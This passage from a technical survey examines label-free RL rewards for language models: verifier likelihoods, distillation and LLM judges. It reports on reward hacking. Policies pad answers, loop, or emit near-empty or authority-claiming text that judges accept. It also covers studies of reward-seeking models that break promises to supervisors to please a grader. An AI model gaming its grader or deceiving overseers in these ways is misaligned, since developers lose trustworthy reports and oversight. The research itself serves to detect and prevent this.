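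GRPO then computes a separate advantage at each position by comparing, for example, the 40th token of one response with the 40th tokens of the others. The comparison is rough because the 40th token may complete a name in one response and begin a new sentence in another, and the end of a name is nearly always easier to predict.

The advantage also does not account for what a token leads to. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives an example from a closely related method. A small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger model that scored its tokens penalised the ones that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

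### Why the best policy is not a copy of the verifier

Gorbett and Shirazi also describe a simpler version with one score per response. If that score is the log-probability of the whole response, we can work out exactly what training maximises. Over the policy's responses, the KL divergence from the verifier, KL(π ‖ V), is the average of log π(y) − log V(y), and the policy's entropy, H(π), is the average of −log π(y). Putting the two together gives

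average of log V(y) = −H(π) − KL(π ‖ V).

Gorbett and Shirazi conclude from this identity that training pulls the policy towards the verifier. But the reward also rises when the policy's entropy falls, which changes the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the verifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that copies these probabilities has a KL divergence of zero and an entropy of 1.03, so its average reward is −1.03. A policy that always gives the first response has a KL divergence of 0.69 and an entropy of zero, so its average reward is −0.69. Always giving the verifier's most likely response is optimal, because every policy's average reward is a weighted average of log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2, and log 0.5 is the largest of these.

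A KL penalty towards the reference policy makes this less extreme. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref × V^(1/β). If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the first response still gets 99.4% of the probability.

The token-level version, which Gorbett and Shirazi used in their main experiments, has no such exact solution, and they call it a heuristic. It pushes the model in a similar direction, since the more predictable token at each position gets the higher advantage.

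### Totals favour short responses and averages favour padding

As with confidence rewards, a total over tokens favours short responses and an average favours predictable filler. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, ran into the first problem when they trained small models on a larger model's probabilities. Their models began to output empty responses, and they corrected for it by dividing by length. Gorbett and Shirazi's response-level score is also an average per token. These invented figures show how filler can then hide a bad passage:

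| Response | Tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 50 | −25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong solution | 50 | −100 | −2.00 |
| Wrong solution, then 450 tokens of filler at −0.05 each | 500 | −122.5 | −0.25 |
| Question restated at −0.1 per token, then an abrupt end at −8 | 41 | −12 | −0.29 |

By the average, the padded wrong solution is the best of the four and the correct one comes third.

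*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in distillation, which trains a policy to match a second model's probabilities. Responses kept getting longer in one run and shrank to just a safe opening in another. The average score rose in both runs while accuracy fell.

The token-level version of CME never computes a score for the whole response, but padding can still help. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a bad token is penalized less in a long response. Filler tokens also get positive advantages if they are more predictable than the other responses' tokens at the same positions.

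### What the most likely text looks like

A language model's most likely text can be far worse than what it normally writes. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this on machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps only the few most likely partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne instead wrote a search guaranteed to find the most likely translation. It can drop a partial translation once that translation is less likely than the best complete one found so far, because adding tokens only lowers its probability.

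A translation model assigned the highest probability to an empty German translation for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the model's most likely translations scored 2.1, while those found by beam search scored 30.3. A stronger model still assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

This can happen even if the model almost never produces an empty translation. If each of the 30 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more likely than that one, although thousands of other good translations may together account for nearly all the remaining probability.

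Dividing by length fixed most of the problem. On a subset of the sentences, the translations with the best average scored 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. But Stahlberg and Byrne only searched a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2 times the length of the source sentence, so their search could not have found long stretches of filler. They also argue that the correction does not fix the underlying fault. A case study in *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) supports their argument, because the model ranked an empty translation first and the best translation tenth.

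In open-ended writing, the typical failure is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue passages from the web. Beam search produced text to which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability than human writing, but the text was bland or kept repeating itself. Most phrases they tested, even those chosen at random, became more probable with each repetition. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of short word sequences were repeats when a model always chose the most likely next token, compared with 0.5% in human text.

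These were small models by current standards, and *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the amount of repetition in the training data strongly affects the problem. But the loops also appear with newer models. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave loops that a policy had produced during distillation to the larger model scoring that policy. The larger model continued the same loop in 93% of cases, and its predictions became more certain as the number of repetitions grew.

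Under CME, a long loop can therefore score close to 0 per token, which is higher than the −0.6 for the thoughtful answer in Gorbett and Shirazi's example.

### What training achieved

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, after discarding its preference labels. They then had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the models' responses to 805 other prompts. The table gives average win rates, with a tie counted as half a win. The last two columns compare each model with its developer's own further-trained version.

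| Starting model | Trained model against starting model | Starting model against developer's version | Trained model against developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned on examples | 61.4% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% | – | – |

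(The paper's heading for the third column reverses the comparison for the first four models, but its other figures show which way round it goes.)

Every trained model beat its starting model, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%. But with 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can reach 1.8 percentage points, so the gains of the two Instruct models could be due to chance. The pretrained Llama model did no better against Llama's Instruct version after training than before.

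The CME model lost to the developer's version of OLMo, which was trained on preferences with DPO, although Gorbett and Shirazi write that CME "matches" it. Its win rate was 44.0%, which closed only about a third of the gap that existed before training. Their claim has more support when each model is compared with the same outside reference model. The starting model won 31.0% of those comparisons, the CME model 36.2% and the DPO model 37.6%, so CME came close to preference training without using any preference labels.

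To find out how much the verifier contributes, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several verifiers. One had random weights, so its probabilities reflected no knowledge of language. They also tried RENT, a method that rewards low entropy in the policy's own predictions.

| Source of the reward | Against starting model | Against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0% | 23.0% |
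| Verifier with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Policy's own low entropy (RENT) | 58.0% | 16.0% |
| Best verifier from another family | 70.0% | 34.0% |

Training with the random verifier produced a gain of 5.8 points over the starting model, much as random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics model in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. Using a frozen copy of the policy as the verifier produced a gain of 13 points, compared with 20 for the best verifier, though the copy contained nothing the policy didn't already have. Relative to the Instruct model, the gains were only 2.2 points with the copy and 11 with the best verifier. The comparison with the Instruct model is therefore better evidence that a verifier from another family adds useful information.

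CME also beat RENT in every comparison, but by only 2.8 and 0.8 points on the two Instruct models. Gorbett and Shirazi ran the random verifier only with Qwen, so it is unclear how much of Llama-3.2-1B's 55.0% came from the verifier's knowledge.

These runs made only one pass through the 5,000 prompts, while the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues took far longer to collapse. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse or drift towards the verifier's style, but acknowledge that they didn't test longer training. They argue that a KL penalty limits such drift, yet their appendix lists its coefficient as zero, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point. No people rated the responses.

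### Whether the policy can game the verifier

Gorbett and Shirazi write that the signal "cannot be gamed through self-consistency" because the verifier is independent of the policy. This is true of agreement between responses. Giving the same answer eight times earns nothing extra, because the verifier scores each response separately and its weights never change. But this protection comes from the fixed weights rather than the verifier's independence, so a frozen copy of the policy would provide it too.

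The policy can still raise its reward by making parts of its response agree with each other. The verifier predicts each token from the tokens before it, which the policy wrote, so the policy can repeat itself to make its next words more predictable to any verifier that tends to continue loops. Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking". During their distillation run, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In 2023, Gu and colleagues had already reported high scores for repeated phrases, especially with small policies. They reduced the problem by mixing the larger model's probabilities into the sampling, with a weight of 20%.

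The verifier's mistakes also remain, and they make this reward hackable, like nearly any other fixed proxy. How often a likely answer is correct depends on the task. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this with seven models, using the verifier's average log-probability. They call this measure cross-model perplexity and use "cross-model entropy" for something else. They report the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

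On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the chance that a right answer scored better than a wrong one was 0.73, compared with 0.59 using the first model's own entropy. On school mathematics it was only 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem and checking whether the two answers matched raised this to 0.90, but took more computation. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on a trivia test, the figure was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to score better than right ones. None of the models that produced these answers had been trained to improve the score, and such training would favour whichever wrong answers the second model overrates.

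A sample response in Gorbett and Shirazi's appendix shows what such an answer might look like. Asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered Canberra and stopped. The CME-trained model also answered Canberra, but added that it was the country's largest city, lay on the northern coast and had over 3 million people. All three claims are false, though they read like an ordinary description of a capital. A single example can't show that the reward caused the errors.

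### What distillation adds

Gorbett and Shirazi describe CME as a form of on-policy distillation. In that method, the policy writes its own responses and a second model, the teacher, scores every token. The usual score is

log T(y_t) − log π(y_t),

where T is the teacher's probability. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this amounts to the teacher's log-probability plus a bonus for the policy's entropy. The bonus cancels the entropy term in the identity above and leaves only −KL(π ‖ T). In the three-response example, copying the probabilities now scores 0 and always giving the first response scores −0.69, so the best policy is a copy of the teacher. CME leaves out the bonus, and so has a different optimum.

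Distillation can work very well. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, who used it to reach 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning from a similar starting point reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours. In two successful distillation runs, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained policy could solve but the original could not solve with enough attempts. The teacher's scores had mainly made correct answers easier to sample.

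Thinking Machines Lab calls the KL score "unhackable", with the qualification that a low KL divergence means desirable behaviour by the teacher's standards. Cui and colleagues showed how much this qualification matters when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so this isn't strictly reward hacking if only accuracy matters, but few users would want the responses.

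A likely reason is that a policy's tokens mostly score below zero, because the policy tends to give them more probability than the teacher does. Inside a loop, the two models agree almost perfectly, so the score is close to zero. Training then makes ordinary text less likely but has little effect on loops. Even before training, the highest-scoring tenth of the policy's responses were almost all wrong and were far more likely to be long and repetitive. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes similar cases, in which a teacher gave high probabilities to malformed text and to reasoning that continued after a valid answer.

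Cui and colleagues tried two remedies that left the teacher unchanged. Ignoring every response that reached the length limit reduced the damage, raising average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a policy already fine-tuned on worked examples avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%.

The entropy bonus doesn't fully preserve variety either. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) that matching a teacher in this way makes responses less varied, because the policy concentrates on what the teacher is most confident about. CME should reduce variety more, since it rewards low entropy directly.

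A more capable teacher doesn't always give better scores. Gorbett and Shirazi found that larger verifiers usually did better. Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the most accurate one improved it the least. On average, that teacher scored the policy's wrong responses higher than its correct ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also found that strong teachers can fail, but their failing teachers still scored correct responses higher overall. The researchers suspect that the score hardly changes under the small adjustments the policy can make at each step. The two studies used different teachers, and the failures may have different causes.

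### What a weaker verifier can teach

Training a policy to match a weaker model usually makes it worse. Li and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it towards its earlier version. The small model lost almost exactly what it had gained. Using a larger model from the same family as the teacher had the same effect, even though the larger model was slightly more accurate than the policy. The policy was learning the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's accuracy.

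CME could in principle do better with a weak verifier, because its optimum is to always give the verifier's most likely response rather than to copy the verifier's distribution. Suppose a verifier gives the right answer to a question a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers 5% each. A policy that starts out right 70% of the time would end up always right, though it would end up always wrong if the verifier's most likely answer were wrong. Gorbett and Jana did not test verifiers less accurate than the model they scored. Gorbett and Shirazi used a 270-million-parameter Gemma verifier to train the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it beat the random verifier. But the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so the smaller verifier was not necessarily weaker at the task.

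A more promising approach is to use the difference between two weak models. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has turned a model T₀ into T₁, the exact solution of that objective gives

log T₁(y) − log T₀(y) = r(y) / β − log Z.

The left side is therefore the original reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised the weaker model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. Imitating the weaker model lowered the larger model's score from 56.7% to about 50%, but rewarding the difference raised it from 56.7% to 63.1%. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on the same idea by adding the difference between two weak models to the predictions of a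 stronger one.

The difference between two models also carries over any flaws in the original reward. Feng and colleagues used weak models trained on problems with checkable answers. Their larger model needed no new labels, but the information about which answers were correct still came from the answer checks in the smaller model's training.

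## Rewarding what a second model judges to be good

Developers can ask an LLM judge whether a response is good, instead of measuring the probability a second model assigns to it. Unlike a likelihood score, the judge's verdict can depend directly on the user's instructions, written criteria or a correct answer in the prompt.

### From a verdict to a reward

One approach keeps the RLHF procedure but replaces the human judges with a model. The model picks the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to its choices. Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution as a plain-text list of principles on matters such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to generate preference data.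 Generating the preference data this way is called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which is also the title of a 2023 paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues on replacing human preference labels.

A judge gives each option a probability, which provides more information than its choice alone. If it gives "A is better" 80%, the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But the 80% measures the judge's confidence that A is better, and A may be only slightly better. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 4^10, about a million, whether A is slightly better or much better.

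A judge can also grade a single response, with the grade used directly as the reward. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5 grades among the several rewards it compared. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so small differences in grades can matter a lot. Grades of 8, 8, 8 and 7 give advantages of +0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last, the same as grades of 8, 8, 8 and 0 would, so a point lost by chance is penalized as much as a complete failure.

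If a correct answer is available, the judge can compare the response with it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the usual set-up, in which the judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and outputs YES or NO for a reward of 1 or 0. This helps when a correct answer can take many forms that a simple program would fail to match. The reward is not label-free, though, because somebody has to supply the reference answers.

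### The human choices that remain

When a judge model replaces the labellers, people still decide what counts as a good answer, but they do so earlier. Anthropic drew on the UN's declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and its own research for the constitution, or list of principles, that it published in May 2023. Anyone can read and criticise such a list more easily than the votes of thousands of contractors. But principles can conflict, for instance when a truthful answer would also help someone commit violence, and the judge's training affects which one prevails. In the 2022 experiments, AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

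The wording of the judge's prompt is another human choice. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge was much harder to fool with near-empty answers when its prompt left out the question and showed only the response and the reference answer. But without the question, a judge cannot check whether the response followed the user's instructions.

Human preferences also enter through the judge's own training. Most judges are chat models trained on text written by people and then on people's ratings or comparisons. If the raters favoured long or flattering answers, the judge may favour them too. Feng and colleagues write that methods based on AI feedback "inevitably embed strong human priors" through the prompt or the specification of the reward.

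A judge model avoids some errors of human labelling, such as those labellers make when they get tired or skip the second answer to save time. It can also score fresh responses at every step of training, whereas human comparisons go out of date as the policy changes. But many labellers' careless errors tend to cancel out in training, while a single judge with a fixed preference for confident answers applies it to every prompt.

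Judges can also lack the same information that human evaluators lack. In the example of the agent that hides error messages, a judge that reads only the log has no more evidence of the errors than a person who reads only the log.

### What judges overrate

The experiments with GPT-5's grades indicate how much those grades favour long answers. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. They report that policies trained on GPT-5's grades wrote answers 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. The average lengths they list suggest a larger difference. With GPT-5's grades, Llama's answers were 43% longer and Qwen's 48% longer than under the researchers' own method, in which an agent picks a reward model or writes a checking program for each prompt. They were also 33% and 37% longer than the untrained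 models' answers.

Some of the extra length may have been useful. GPT-5's average mark for Qwen's chat answers rose from 71.7 to 78.3 out of 100. But GPT-5 provided both the reward and the marks, so a policy that had learned to exploit its bias towards longer answers would also have got better marks. Tests scored by programs gave mixed results. Llama's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 72.0% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, but fell from 49.8% to 43.2% on harder mathematics and from 11.2% to 7.2% on programming problems.

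The same experiments also show an advantage of judges over ordinary reward models. GSM8K's instructions specified a format for the final answer. Three reward models did not account for this, and the Qwen policies trained against them wrote every answer in the format of a different dataset, so all three policies scored 0% on GSM8K. The policy trained on GPT-5's grades scored 92.0%.

Judges can also accept answers with almost no content. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than a statement that a solution would follow. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct, even though its prompt included the right answer.

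The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted them only 9.0% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

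Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 160,000 existing verdicts plus 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, which they labelled as wrong. On most tests, the new judges almost never accepted the near-empty responses. The smaller one also still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. However, the 160,000 verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that had wrongly accepted the collapsed policy's responses. The new judges may have learned its other mistakes, which the added examples did nothing to correct.

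### Which flaw a policy finds

A judge may have many flaws that never affect training. GRPO can reinforce a bad response only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N × p × f.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the bad pattern with the highest exposure, meaning the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step. Exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses the policy samples in a step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern before training starts, and f is the false-positive rate, or how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

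Suppose a policy samples 256 responses per step and sometimes produces one of two bad patterns. The table shows both cases. Lyu and colleagues measured the acceptance rates for one judge, but the shares of responses are illustrative.

| Case | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims special authority for an answer it never gives | 2.0% | 61% | 3.1 |
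| 1 | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 2 | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.5% | 90% | 3.5 |
| 2 | Imitates a system message | 2.0% | 30% | 1.5 |

In the first case, the appeal to theorems fools the judge more easily, but the claim of authority earns more rewards because the policy produces it four times as often. In the second case, the appeal to theorems earns more even though the policy produces it less often. Predicting which one will earn more therefore requires knowing both how easily each fools the judge and how often the policy produces it.

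Exposure also helps to predict when exploitation will start. In the main experiments, each exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation started. A pattern would need about 128 steps to reach 400 rewards at a constant 3.1 rewards per step, and almost 350 steps at 1.2. In practice, rewards come faster over time because each one makes the pattern more common.

### Testing the prediction

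Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge with access to the correct answer supplied the only reward. A separate program checked the answers only to record when the judge was wrong. The researchers studied 14 bad patterns known from earlier work, including lone symbols, random characters and instructions to the grader.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted everything would give fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with examples of the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies to vary how often a pattern appeared without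 changing how often a given judge accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Three used policies without planted patterns, for comparison. A pattern counted as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

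| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions of the first exploited pattern | Exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Frequency in the policy's responses | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The last column gives the chance, across the 24 runs with the four main judges, that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure on this comparison. It does much worse at picking the first pattern to be exploited in a run, because several patterns can have high rates. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

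The researchers did six more runs with pairs of patterns like those in the example, each pair making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps, but before its midpoint.

### Hard prompts and accurate judges

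All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none in runs on easier problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight. A higher false-positive rate on hard problems doesn't explain the difference, because the judges' rate was about the same on both sets.

This happens because GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses to a prompt, each accepted response gets an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% to easy ones. The corresponding advantages are 2 and 0.75, so a successful exploit gets more than twice as much weight in the policy update on a hard problem as on an easy one.

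Averaging over a bad pattern's successes and failures makes the difference clearer. Its average advantage is

(f − q) / √(q × (1 − q)),

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Take the claim of authority that a judge accepts 61% of the time. Its average advantage is +1.03 if q is 20% and −0.06 if q is 64%. The same flaw in the same judge is therefore well worth exploiting on hard problems and slightly counterproductive on easy ones. (The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause, although the gap in advantages remained within a single source.)

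This is a problem for the usual argument for LLM judges, that they can grade work too difficult or open-ended for other methods. If a policy rarely gets a good answer accepted, a trick that works half the time may earn it the most reward.

Choosing a more accurate judge may not help. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned version accepted two of the near-empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

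Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers could not expose this weakness, because those answers almost never contain the patterns. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran into the same problem when they labelled a policy's ordinary responses.

### Removing one flaw at a time

A developer who finds a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts can block it with a simple rule. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four repeated runs. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

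Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four paired runs where the more common pattern dominated at first, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. Once nearly all responses follow the first pattern, q is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it occasionally. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so the first exploit remained.

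A judge with very few flaws is safer than a patched one. xVerify, a small specialised judge, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. General-purpose judges vary widely, even recent ones. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted a lone symbol as a correct answer on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, short training runs and deliberately planted patterns. In the main runs, planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent. Without planted patterns, no policy exploited a judge within 300 steps. But in the collapsed run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy learned to give near-empty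 answers that the researchers hadn't set out to teach it, so this kind of failure doesn't require planting.

A developer can estimate exposure only for patterns that someone has already thought of, and a larger policy may produce new ones. Sampling can also miss patterns whose natural frequency is low. A pattern that appears once in 10,000 responses has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 4,000, the number used for each set of problems.

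### Whether policies learn to please the grader

Exposure describes a policy that finds flaws by chance and then repeats what worked. A policy could also learn to reason about its grader and work out what will score well. It might then use a flaw it had almost never exploited before, so its earlier responses would give little warning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model, including a reward model, an LLM judge or a program. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model does exactly what people want as long as the grader rewards exactly that. This also makes it hard to detect during training,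 since a model that follows its instructions and a model that follows its expectations about the grader can give identical answers.

To separate the two, the researchers change what the model believes about the grader:

1. They write two sets of synthetic documents. One set describes a grader that rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reverses the two preferences.
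2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task and measure how differently they behave.

The researchers keep these claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between a grader and users as a test and chose the users' option.

They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and can then finish a programming job only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of cases in which the model broke it.

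| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preference far more closely than the early one, and often explained the choice in its written reasoning. But it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little. Nearly all of the difference came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. With the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any documents about honesty make honesty more salient.

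A second experiment avoids this problem by using preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the trend varied between tasks. When the documents contrasted two parties that did not include the grader, such as users and developers, the difference changed little during training, which makes it unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

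Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to be connected. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. The documents shifted its behaviour towards what the grader favoured by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training on one kind of cheating may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

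These findings come from versions of o3 that lacked the safety training a released model would normally get, and the increase over time comes from a single training run. The test shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but it can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a situation, so a model that reasons about graders in programming tasks may not do so in ordinary conversation.

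*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this result doesn't refute the findings on o3. It does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning with an automatic grader measurably increases reward-seeking.

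### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may help determine whether a model becomes reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

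Suppose a policy can earn reward on a task either through a habit that works only on that task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward, which works on every task. The habit starts out 1,000 times as common, and each training update on a task multiplies the weight of both strategies by 1.01. After 1,000 updates on one task, the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead split evenly across ten tasks, each task's habit is reinforced 100 times and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the grader is reinforced all 1,000 times and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it nearly 8 times as common as any one task's habit.

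The shared bias in Ding's model of majority-vote collapse grows in much the same way. However, the calculation overstates how easily a rare strategy spreads, because in real training a policy seldom samples such a strategy and so seldom reinforces it. The strategies may also depend on one another, and some tasks may have graders that are hard to predict.

Apollo Research reports testing the framework on several training pipelines, but a correct account of how traits spread would not by itself show that reward-seeking is common in today's models. The framework matters for LLM judges because they can grade chat, essays and translations as well as mathematics, which makes it easier to train one policy on many kinds of task. Developers would normally expect this variety to discourage narrow tricks, since a trick that works on one task often fails on the next. Højmark and colleagues point out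 that it may not discourage reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly anticipates each grader gets a high reward on every task.

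## Whether different models make different mistakes

A reward from a second model, whether a likelihood or a verdict, can correct the policy only if the second model is right where the policy is wrong. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because two accurate models can fail on the same questions.

### What independent errors would mean

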